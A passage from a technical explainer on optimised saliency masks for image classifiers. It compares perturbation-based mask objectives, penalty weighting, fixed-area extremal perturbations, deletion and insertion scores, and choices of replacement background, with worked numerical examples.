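# Saliency masks optimised against a model's output: method, cost, stability and faithfulness

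## What an optimised mask is and how it differs from gradient and occlusion maps

A saliency map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input, such as each pixel of an image, a number for how much it matters to the model's output. An optimised mask is a saliency map found by search. A program hides part of the image, checks how the output changes, adjusts what it hides and tries again, until it finds a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, or one that sustains the prediction on its own. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) described this search for image classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*.

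People mostly use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on the relevant part of its input. When Fong and Vedaldi explained a classifier's "chocolate sauce" label, the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They suspected that the training photographs with that label contained more spoons than jars, and confirmed this by checking some of them. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies with good accuracy by using the snow in the background. The experimenters had deliberately put snow behind every wolf, and a saliency map revealed that the classifier relied on it.

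### Logits, probabilities and scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes one number, called a logit, for each class it can name. Classifiers for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most saliency experiments, compute a thousand logits. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. For example, logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

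A saliency map can explain either a logit or a probability, and the choice affects what the map shows. Suppose someone paints out a cat in the picture, and the cat logit drops from 1 to −1 while the dog logit stays at 2. The dog probability rises to 0.84, though the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and they also computed their saliency maps from logits. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out another problem with probabilities. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, redundant pieces of evidence for a confident prediction each look weaker than they would on the logit. However, users of the classifier read the probability, and Fong and Vedaldi's search minimises it. "Score" here means whichever of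 the two a method explains.

### Maps from gradients

The gradient of the score measures how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel value changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is in training, finds all these slopes in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues made a map directly from the slopes. At each pixel, they took the size of the steepest slope among the three colour channels, and they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

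Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. The product is a linear estimate of how much the model's score would fall if that pixel were set to zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use many gradients in place of one. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′ that stands for absence, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's distance from the baseline:

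IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network produces feature maps, coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each map in a convolutional layer, usually the last. It then adds up the maps, weighted by those averages, and discards negative values. On VGG, a widely used network at the time, this gives a 14 by 14 grid, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the image.

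*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey from July 2026, still defines the three pixel-level methods this way. It adds that gradient times input is integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero.

### Maps from hiding parts of the image

The other family of methods alters the image instead of using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

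*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which first cuts the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of them, records the score each time, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to altered images that stay close to the original. Each superpixel's saliency is its coefficient in the linear model. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists the LIME software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. The result depends heavily on how the image is cut, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of cutting images of documents.

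*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks instead of superpixels. It multiplies the image by thousands of these masks, each a coarse grid of zeros and ones enlarged until its edges are soft, and runs the model on every result. Each pixel's saliency is the average score over the masked images that left it visible.

Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the model's outputs. They also make large changes to the image, so they can measure effects that the gradient at a single point misses. But occlusion moves its square along a fixed route, and LIME and RISE choose their masks at random, so none of them uses earlier results to choose the next mask.

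### The mask as the object of the search

An optimised mask combines the two families: it hides large parts of the image, and it uses gradients to decide what to hide next. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. The masked image is m·x + (1 − m)·r, pixel by pixel, with r a replacement such as a blurred copy of the picture. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Only the mask changes, in a loop:

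1. Build the masked image from the current mask.
2. Run the model on it and read the score.
3. Backpropagate from the score through the model, and on through the masking formula, to get the slope of the score with respect to every mask value.
4. Move every mask value a small step in the direction that lowers the score (or raises it, if the aim is to preserve the prediction), while penalties keep the region small and smooth. Clip the values to stay between 0 and 1.
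5. Go back to the first step.

Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask for each image over 300 rounds, using GoogLeNet, a mid-2010s classifier. Each mask had 28 by 28 values, which they enlarged to cover the image.

The optimised mask is also a gradient method. A plain gradient map evaluates the gradient once, at the intact image. Mask optimisation evaluates it hundreds of times, nearly always at images with large parts missing, and the earlier gradients determine which masked image comes next. Integrated gradients also evaluates gradients at altered images, but it fades every pixel by the same proportion along a path fixed in advance.

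Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, and it works with any model that has usable gradients. But Petsiuk and colleagues list it among the methods that assume access to a model's internals, which is reasonable because the third step of the loop needs those gradients. Someone who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs can run LIME or RISE, but not this method.

Anyone can check an optimised mask by making the edit it describes. In Fong and Vedaldi's example, a backpropagation method called contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the rear bumper of a photographed truck, but perturbing a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Perturbing a box that they placed with the help of the optimised mask greatly reduced the probability. Fong and Vedaldi invented the mask method and chose this single picture, so it is not evidence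 of how the two methods compare in general. It does illustrate that a region can look like a sensible explanation and still fail the most direct test, which is whether perturbing it lowers the probability.

### The argument from the linear classifier

Fong and Vedaldi begin their case against the plain gradient with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. Its gradient is w for every image. With three pixels and weights w = (3, −1, 2), an image with only the first pixel lit, (1, 0, 0), scores 3 + b, and an image with only the third lit, (0, 0, 1), scores 2 + b. Different pixels contribute to the two scores, but the gradient map is (3, −1, 2) both times, so it describes the classifier and gives no information about the image.

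To fix this, they measure how the score changes as one begins to delete pixels. If deletion means multiplying the image by a mask m, the score of the masked image is Σ wᵢmᵢxᵢ + b. The derivative with respect to mᵢ at m = 1, where no pixel has been deleted, is wᵢxᵢ. This gives (3, 0, 0) for the first image and (0, 0, 2) for the second. A pixel now counts only if its weight and its value are both nonzero.

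Simonyan and colleagues had used the same linear model to motivate the gradient, arguing that the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is for the class. Weight size does rank pixels by how much an arbitrary change to them would matter, whereas w times x ranks them by how much their actual values contribute to the prediction. The second ranking seems clearly better for explaining one prediction about one image. However, w times x is zero wherever x is zero, so a black pixel can never count, even if the classifier relies on its being black. This happens because deleting a pixel here means setting it to black. With some other replacement r, the derivative becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the explanation depends on r as well as on the image.

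In real networks, gradients do vary from image to image, and Fong and Vedaldi say only that non-linearity reduces the problem without eliminating it. They suggest that this can explain why gradient maps are diffuse and highlight regions with nothing evident in them. More importantly, the argument alone supports only multiplying the gradient by the input, which for a linear classifier gives exactly w times x. A linear classifier needs no search, because the effect of deleting any set of pixels is the sum of their separate effects. The reason to search in a deep network is that the combined effect is not that sum.

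### Two features that back each other up

A function of two features is enough to show this. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that the score grows with the total evidence and stops at 1. Take the input (1, 1), where 0 would mean that a feature is absent. This is like a photograph of two dogs, either of which would be enough for the label "dog". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that saturates in this way to show that gradients and one-at-a-time perturbation both fail on it.

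At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change in either feature doesn't change the score. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. Removing only the first feature leaves the score at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for the second, so a sliding square that covers one dog at a time assigns zero to both. Yet removing both features takes the score from 1 to 0, so a gradient map and an occlusion map would both leave blank the two places that contain all of the evidence.

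Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, object that the gradient reflects infinitesimal changes, which in a highly non-linear model need not resemble a change large enough to alter the decision. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that occlusion can miss any combination of pixels too spread out for the patch to cover at once.

Integrated gradients credits both features. Its path runs through the points (α, α) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). While α is below 0.5, the sum is below 1 and both slopes are 1; beyond that, both are 0. The average slope is 0.5, so each feature gets 0.5, and the two add up to the full score of 1. LIME and RISE can detect the pair too, because some of their random masks hide both features. An ordinary linear fit to the four on-off combinations also gives each feature 0.5. LIME's values are smaller because it gives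 more weight to images close to the original, and the score falls only in the combination farthest from it, where both features are hidden.

For the mask loop, the score is min(1, m₁ + m₂). At the mask (0.4, 0.4), the score is 0.8 and both slopes are 1, so descent lowers both values together until it reaches (0, 0) and a score of 0. At (1, 1), where nothing has been removed, both slopes are zero, as they are for the plain gradient, so descent on the score leaves the mask unchanged. A joint search can therefore find the pair only if it computes gradients where much of the input is already removed. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already suppresses nearly all of the score.

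Integrated gradients handles the example without any search, but it can miss a difference that a search would find. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which Sarpong and Commey use for a different purpose, again at (1, 1). From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the first function. However, removing either feature brings the score of this second function to 0, while the first function's score falls to 0 only when both are removed. An optimised mask is meant to find the smallest deletion that brings the score to 0, which is both features for the first function and one for the second. The mask is still incomplete in the second case, because it marks one feature and omits the other, which is just as necessary.

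### Deletion and insertion scores

One way to compare the quality of maps is to check whether each falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, in which case a map that correctly marks the road would lose points. They proposed two measures that use only the model and the map's ranking of the pixels.

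For the deletion score, remove pixels from the most salient downwards, a batch at a time, run the model after each batch, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. Lower is better, since a map that puts the decisive pixels first makes the probability fall early. For the insertion score, begin with the whole image removed, restore pixels in the same order, and take the area under that curve, where higher is better. With invented numbers:

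| Fraction of pixels removed or restored | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability while deleting | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probability while inserting | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips under each curve, each 0.25 wide. On the deletion curve their average heights are 0.60, 0.20, 0.075 and 0.025, so the deletion score is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The same calculation for the other row gives an insertion score of 0.675. A worse map, with a deletion curve of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.00, would have a deletion score of about 0.54.

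Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how pixels are removed. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant grey for deletion but start insertion from a blurred image, because sharp-edged fragments on a plain background can create false evidence for a class. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. Qi and colleagues use one heavily blurred image for both, because they found that the milder blur did not always reduce the network's confidence to zero. The same method therefore gets different scores in the two papers, and scores are comparable only within one set-up.

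On 5,000 ImageNet images and the network VGG19, Qi and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.048 and an insertion score of 0.416 for Fong and Vedaldi's mask at full resolution, compared with 0.108 and 0.514 for RISE. The mask did much better than RISE on deletion, which is very nearly the quantity its search minimises, but worse on insertion. Qi and colleagues recommend reading the two scores together because a mask can lower the probability through its own pattern without covering the evidence for the class. Such a mask has a good deletion score, but the pixels it ranks highest do little to restore the prediction.

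## Writing the objective: what to remove, what to keep and how much

Gradient descent lowers a single number, so one formula has to include everything the mask should achieve. Fong and Vedaldi wrote two such formulas, one for deleting evidence and one for preserving it. Below, x[m] is the image after masking with m, f is the score of the class, and Σ is a sum over all mask values.

The deletion objective is:

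minimise λ Σ(1 − m) + f(x[m])

The first term counts the removed pixels, because 1 − m equals 1 where the mask removes a pixel and 0 where it keeps one. The second term is the score of whatever the mask leaves visible. The first term is weighted by λ, so removing another pixel lowers the objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ. Without this penalty, the search could remove the whole image.

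The preservation objective reverses both terms:

minimise λ Σm − f(x[m])

Now every kept pixel costs λ, and the minus sign makes descent raise the score. Without a price, keeping the whole image would do.

### Necessary evidence and sufficient evidence

Deletion searches for evidence that the prediction needs, and preservation for evidence that is enough on its own. The two regions can be quite different. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) calls them the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region, and shows both for a photograph of a seal. The sufficient region contains little more than parts of the face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise a seal in it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for a seal.

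The same paper proposes looking for one region that does both jobs. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi later wrote this hybrid as a difference of two scores:

maximise f(x[m]) − f(x[1 − m])

The first score comes from the marked region alone, and the second from the image with that region removed.

The two small functions from the previous section show how the three objectives differ. In min(1, x₁ + x₂) either feature is enough for the full score, while x₁x₂ needs both. At the input (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement and a price below 0.5 per feature, the best masks mark:

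| Objective | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | both features | one feature |
| Preservation | one feature | both features |
| Hybrid | both features | both features |

Deletion and preservation each distinguish the two functions, in opposite directions, but the hybrid does not. The region marked by its mask sustains the score when kept and destroys it when removed, but the mask doesn't show whether one feature would have been enough. Running deletion and preservation separately therefore gives more information than running the hybrid once.

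The two regions must overlap if showing more of the image never lowers the score. If a sufficient region lay entirely outside a destroying region, removing the destroying region would leave the sufficient one intact and the score would stay high, which is a contradiction. Real classifiers do sometimes give a lower score when more of the image is shown, as the porcupine example below shows.

When the evidence is redundant, preservation has to leave some of it out. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced SEAMS, a preservation method, and ran it on fourteen ImageNet photographs that each show several objects of one class, such as a basket of strawberries. The masks covered only one or a few of the objects. Trędowicz and colleagues call this a direct consequence of the objective and not a failure to locate the objects, which seems right. But it would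 be wrong to read the unmarked strawberries as irrelevant to the classifier, since any of them might have been sufficient evidence. Preservation likewise has two equally good answers for the first function in the table above.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats sufficiency and necessity as two ends of an adjustable trade-off. Adjusting the balance between them revealed sets of important features that a search for either property alone would miss. The paper also found that many of the common saliency methods it evaluated do not reliably identify either the necessary or the sufficient features.

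### Why deletion gave better maps on hard images

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, compared deletion and preservation masks on the same images and preferred the deletion masks. They argue that an image always contains some positive evidence for the class, which a mask can delete. When an image is difficult and its score is already low, preservation has to amplify weak evidence, which may be hard to do without introducing artefacts. A few of the preservation masks also failed to converge because of numerical instability.

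They judged this by eye and report no measurement, but their other examples fit the explanation. GoogLeNet recognised only 8% of the validation images labelled "sunglasses", and for many of them the class probability was below 0.05. The deletion masks still marked the glasses in most of the 50 images.

Part of the trouble is the preservation objective. Its stated goal is to keep the score at least as high as it was, but the formula rewards any further increase. If the original probability is 0.05, for example, raising it above 0.05 is still rewarded. An objective that only required matching the original score would avoid this, and the rate-distortion methods below use one.

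### The full 2017 objective

Fong and Vedaldi's complete deletion objective adds a smoothness penalty and random shifts of the image:

minimise λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ|∇m|^β + average over τ of f(x_τ[M])

- The first term is the price on removed area, with λ₁ = 0.0001.
- The second term is total variation. It takes the difference between each mask value and its neighbours, raises the size of each difference to the power β = 3, and adds them up, with λ₂ = 0.01.
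- In the third term, f is the softmax probability, x_τ is the image after a random shift of up to three pixels, and M is the 28 by 28 mask after eightfold enlargement and blurring.

The smoothness penalty, the shifts and the enlargement are there to prevent adversarial masks, which the next section covers.

The default weights push strongly towards soft-edged masks and only weakly towards small ones. The mask has 784 values, so removing the entire image adds a penalty of only 0.078, less than a tenth of the reduction in the objective from taking a probability from 1 to 0. A sharp-edged square hole of 10 by 10 mask values has an area penalty of 0.01. Its outline has 40 jumps from 0 to 1, each with a penalty of 0.01, which add up to 0.40, forty times the area penalty. Spreading a jump over four equal steps reduces its penalty to a sixteenth, because 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625.

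To make masks for locating objects, Fong and Vedaldi raised λ₁ to 0.001, lowered β to 2 and minimised the summed probability of the top five classes. These changes were meant to make the masks sharper and cover more of each object. With one method of turning maps into boxes, the localisation error on ImageNet fell from 46.0% to 43.2%. Because the weights and the target changed together, it is unclear which change reduced the error.

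### The objection to penalty weights

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised this design, which two of them had created. The score, the area and the smoothness are "not commensurate". The score is a probability or a logit, the area is a count of pixels, and the smoothness is a sum of powers of differences, so there is no natural way to weight them against each other. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the results.

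Suppose we run deletion on the two small functions with a penalty of 0.6 per removed feature. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), removing both features lowers the score by 1 but adds a penalty of 1.2, so the best mask removes nothing and the map is blank. For x₁x₂, removing one feature lowers the score by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.6, so the map marks one feature. A reader could conclude that the first model relies on nothing, when the map is blank only because the penalty was too high. The best mask for the first function also never removes exactly one feature, whatever the penalty. It removes both when the penalty per feature is below 0.5 and neither when it is above 0.5. Penalising the mask's area can therefore make some mask sizes impossible to obtain.

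Fong and Vedaldi had run into this problem when they applied masks to layers inside VGG-16 instead of to the image. They needed a different λ₁ for most layers, from 0.00005 on a 112 by 112 grid up to 0.01 on a 7 by 7 grid, partly because the penalty is a sum over the mask's values and a larger grid therefore needs a smaller λ₁. Grid size doesn't explain all of the variation, because with their settings the total penalty for removing everything is about 0.63 on the largest grid and 0.49 on the smallest, but only 0.08 on a middle layer of 28 by 28.

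Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compare old and new masks in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*. The old masks consistently form a single connected blob, even when the image contains several objects of the class, and some miss the object completely. Fong and colleagues attribute the single blob to the smoothness penalty and think the instability probably comes in part from competition between the penalties. However, the old masks are for GoogLeNet and the new ones are for VGG16, so some of the differences may come from the networks.

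### Fixing the area instead

Fong and colleagues solve this problem by choosing the area in advance and optimising only the score. For a chosen fraction a of the image, they look for the highest-scoring mask that covers exactly that fraction. They build every mask from overlapping soft-edged discs, which keeps it smooth without a penalty.

Gradient descent still needs some way to hold the area at a. Simply requiring the mask values to add up to the right total is not enough, because a uniformly grey mask can satisfy that. Instead, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a vector r that contains only zeros and then ones, with a fraction a of ones. The area loss is the squared distance between the two:

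R = Σ(sorted m − r)²

Suppose a five-pixel mask, m = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7), has a target area of 40%, or two pixels.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Target r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The loss is 0.51. To backpropagate, the program sends each difference back to the pixel whose value produced it. Gradient descent then raises the first and fifth pixels towards 1 and lowers the other three towards 0, pushing hardest on the third pixel, whose value of 0.6 is farthest from its target. The grey mask (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) also adds up to two pixels, but its loss is higher, at 1.20. The area loss therefore fixes the mask's size and also makes it nearly black and white.

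The area loss does not depend on which pixels the mask keeps. The masks (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) both have a loss of zero, and only the score can distinguish them.

The area loss also has a weight, but this one does not set a trade-off. Fong and colleagues make it as large as the numerics allow, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the search, so that the mask meets the target almost exactly regardless of the precise weight. A small mismatch always remains because the mask has soft edges and the target has none. This mismatch is useful because it favours compact shapes with short outlines.

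The last step is to choose the area. Fong and colleagues search separately for masks covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. They take the smallest area whose mask scores at least as high as the whole image, and call that mask an extremal perturbation. The mask had to cover 5% of the image for a mousetrap, 20% for a porcupine and 80% for one photograph of a vulture. The threshold is still a choice, since one could accept some fraction of the original score, but unlike λ it has a plain meaning.

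Newer methods do not always go this far. *SSplain* (2025), which explains classifiers of an eye disease in premature babies, makes the sparsity of the mask a hard constraint but keeps smoothness as a weighted penalty, so users still have to choose how much smoothness counts against the other terms.

### Does the score rise with area?

If a classifier gathers evidence from across the image, the best mask of 10% should score at least as high as the best mask of 5%. Fong and colleagues found that this held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They conclude that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically, meaning more evidence gives a higher score.

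The figure is weaker than it sounds, because the test compared only areas below the extremal one. If it used the six areas listed above, as the general set-up states, then an image with an extremal area of 5% or 10% has no two smaller areas to compare and passes automatically. About a third of the first 60 validation images have an extremal area that small. Nearly half have an extremal area of 20%, which leaves one comparison, between 5% and 10%.

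The score can fall when the mask grows beyond the extremal area. In one photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) describes the same pattern, in which the score rises as the first masks in the search reveal the relevant regions, then falls as larger masks add irrelevant ones.

### Could a smaller mask do as well?

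Fong and colleagues claim that any mask smaller than the extremal mask must score below the threshold. In practice, this holds only under several conditions.

First, the search would have to find the best mask of each area. If a 20% mask reaches the threshold, then 20% is enough, and anyone can check this by running the model once. A failed search at 10% is much weaker evidence that 10% is too little, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves, and a better 10% mask may exist.

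Second, the search considers only smooth masks. A speckled mask of 8% might reach the threshold, possibly by producing a pattern that raises the classifier's score without being evidence for the class. Excluding such masks is sensible, but then the claim should be that no smaller smooth mask reaches the threshold.

The search also tries only a grid of areas, so it can miss the smallest sufficient mask. If it succeeds at 20% and fails at 10%, the smallest sufficient mask could have an area of 12%.

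Computational complexity also gives a reason to doubt any general guarantee. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a version of the problem that replaces removed inputs with random values. They report that deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that researchers presume to be much harder than NP. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times the size of the smallest one. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better, since none can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1.

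These are worst-case results about networks that someone could construct. They do not show that the search fails on ordinary photographs, and do not apply directly to a fixed blurred background, where checking a mask takes one run of the model. Still, it is safest to treat the area of an extremal mask as an upper limit on how much of the image the classifier needs.

### Matching the score instead of maximising it

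Macdonald and colleagues borrow their objective from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after decompression. In their version, the rate is the number of inputs kept. The distortion is the expected squared change in the score when random values fill in the rest:

D(S) = average of ½ (f(x) − f(y))²

Here S is the set of kept inputs and y is the refilled image. If the original image scores 0.9, and half of the refilled images score 0.9 and half score 0.5, the distortion is ½ × ½ × 0.4² = 0.04. The explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays within a chosen limit.

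This preservation objective penalises a rise in the score as well as a fall, so the search is not rewarded for amplifying weak evidence. The distortion also grows when the score varies from one random filling to another, so a set that gives the right score only on average does not qualify.

To search by gradient descent, Macdonald and colleagues replace the set with a mask of values between 0 and 1 and minimise D(m) + λ Σm. This again requires choosing a weight, λ, to balance distortion against mask size. They used 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for photographs, after tuning on a single image from each collection. They then tested the masks on 50 images per collection by revealing inputs in order of relevance on a random background. The distortion fell fastest with their masks on the digits, but on the photographs this was true only while a small part of the image was visible, which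 is the range the method targets.

In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) define the problem as minimising the distortion for a fixed number of retained inputs, which is the same idea as fixing the area. In most of their experiments, however, they use a weighted penalty, and they note that the solution may not be unique. They also describe a greedy method that needs no weight. It starts from an empty mask and repeatedly adds whichever input lowers the distortion most, which is practical only when there are few inputs to test or the mask is very small.

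Kolek and colleagues also show that how much of an image a mask keeps depends on what is counted. They masked wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, instead of pixels. Keeping a large smooth area then takes few coefficients, while keeping fine detail takes many. For a photograph of a snail, the pixel mask marked the inner shell and part of the head, while the wavelet mask showed that the shell alone was enough.

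### One ordering for all areas

Singh and Namboodiri optimise masks of many areas at once, so they don't have to choose a single area. The search adjusts a ranking value for each pixel. Smoothing these values and cutting them at 20 thresholds gives 20 masks, whose areas grow in equal steps from only the top-ranked pixels to nearly all of them. The objective is the sum of the class logits over all the masked images. They maximise it to reveal evidence, minimise it for the complementary masks to delete evidence, or combine the two.

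No area penalty is needed, because pixels near the top of the ranking appear in almost every mask, and the objective therefore improves most when the decisive pixels come first. Using equal steps weights every area equally, which is also a choice, but at least it is the same for every image.

When masks come from a single ordering of regions, each larger mask contains the smaller ones, which need not be true of extremal perturbations. This nesting can exclude the best mask at some sizes. Suppose that region A alone scores 0.6, while B and C score 1 together and 0 separately. The best single region is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ordering can give the best mask at both sizes.

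Singh and Namboodiri compared their maps with those from four other methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on small images from three datasets. Their maps scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons on insertion, deletion and the difference between the two. However, the comparison favoured their maps, because their objective is nearly the same quantity as the test and none of the other four methods optimises anything. They compared their maps with other optimised masks only visually.

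### Probability, logit or embedding

The objective also depends on which model output it uses. Fong and Vedaldi used the softmax probability in 2017, and Fong and colleagues switched to the logit in 2019. Kolek and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If masking turned the logits (2, 1, 0) into (5, 4, 3), the squared change in the first logit would be 9, while the squared change in its probability would be 0. Matching logits therefore penalises changes that have no effect on the prediction.

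Unlike logits, probabilities also respond to evidence for other classes, as with the painted-out cat in the previous section. A preservation mask can therefore improve its score by hiding a competing object, and a deletion mask can do so by leaving one visible. The logit is the better choice for someone who wants only the evidence for one class.

The choice between probabilities and logits also affects the penalty weight, λ, because a probability can change by at most 1, whereas logits have no fixed range. Kolek and colleagues explained a classifier of musical instruments through its logits and found that, for mallet instruments, the distortion was so small relative to the penalty that the best mask removed nearly everything. They conclude that λ may need adjusting from one input to the next, especially with logits.

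The search can also match the network's internal description of the image, called an embedding, instead of the score of one class. SEAMS uses one formula for all of these targets:

minimise average of ‖g(x[m]) − g(x)‖² + 2α

Here g is whichever output the user wants to preserve, and the average runs over random crops, shifts and colour changes of the masked image. The budget α is an upper limit on the fraction of the image that the mask keeps. The program scales the raw mask values so that their mean equals α, then caps them at 1. With α = 0.4, raw values of (3, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) become (1.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and after the 1.2 is capped at 1, the mask keeps 36% of the image. The search adjusts α along with the mask, starting from 0.25. The formula has no smoothness term.

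Trędowicz and colleagues applied this to a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, to which a vision transformer gave a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask that preserved the "ice cream" probability needed a budget of 1.6% and concentrated on the white scoop. The mask for "chocolate sauce" needed 1.4% and concentrated on the brown drizzle. The mask that preserved the whole-image embedding needed 10.5% and covered both. An embedding mask can therefore include evidence that the class in question does not depend on. Singh and Namboodiri found something similar when they matched the later layers of VGG16. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the cat influenced the earlier of these layers but had less effect closer to the class logit.

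Over ten images, the average SEAMS budgets for the same transformer were 1.7% for a class probability, 8.6% for the summary embedding and 6.3% for the embeddings of the individual image patches. Some of the difference may come from how the objective weighs error against budget, which was also the 2019 objection. The weight on the budget was 2 in every case, but the squared error of a probability cannot exceed 1, while that of an embedding has no such limit. The budgets therefore do not establish that the summary embedding depends on five times as many pixels as the class probability.

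The budgets also depend on what fills the rest of the image. During the search, SEAMS puts blurred and distorted copies of the picture behind the mask. When Trędowicz and colleagues tested the finished class-probability masks, the average probability over the ten images was 0.93 on a blurred background and 0.68 on plain grey.

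## Choosing the replacement and preventing adversarial masks

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a mask search must replace the pixels it removes. The choice of replacement matters a good deal, since the SEAMS masks in the previous section scored 0.93 on a blurred background and 0.68 on plain grey. It also affects how easily the search can change the score through the mask's pattern, without removing or keeping any evidence.

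### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi considered three replacements. For a pixel u with mask value m(u), the masked image contains:

- constant colour: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ, where μ is an average colour;
- noise: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u), where η(u) is an independent random value at each pixel;
- blur: a weighted average of the pixels around u, with bell-shaped weights of width σ·(1 − m(u)).

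With blur, the mask value sets the blur width at each pixel. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 0 applies the full blur, which Fong and Vedaldi set at σ = 10 pixels. Fong and colleagues kept this form in 2019. Qi and colleagues instead mix the image with one heavily blurred copy. The two methods differ at intermediate mask values. At 0.5, mixing keeps fine detail at half its contrast, whereas varying the width gives a blur of 5 pixels, which removes most of that detail.

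A constant colour removes all texture but leaves a flat patch, and the patch's outline still shows the object's shape if the mask follows the object closely. Noise leaves the same outline and adds a grainy texture. Blur leaves the rough shape and the main colours.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs, filled each hole in four ways and measured how much Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, could still recognise. The fourth way used an inpainter, a network that fills holes in pictures with plausible content.

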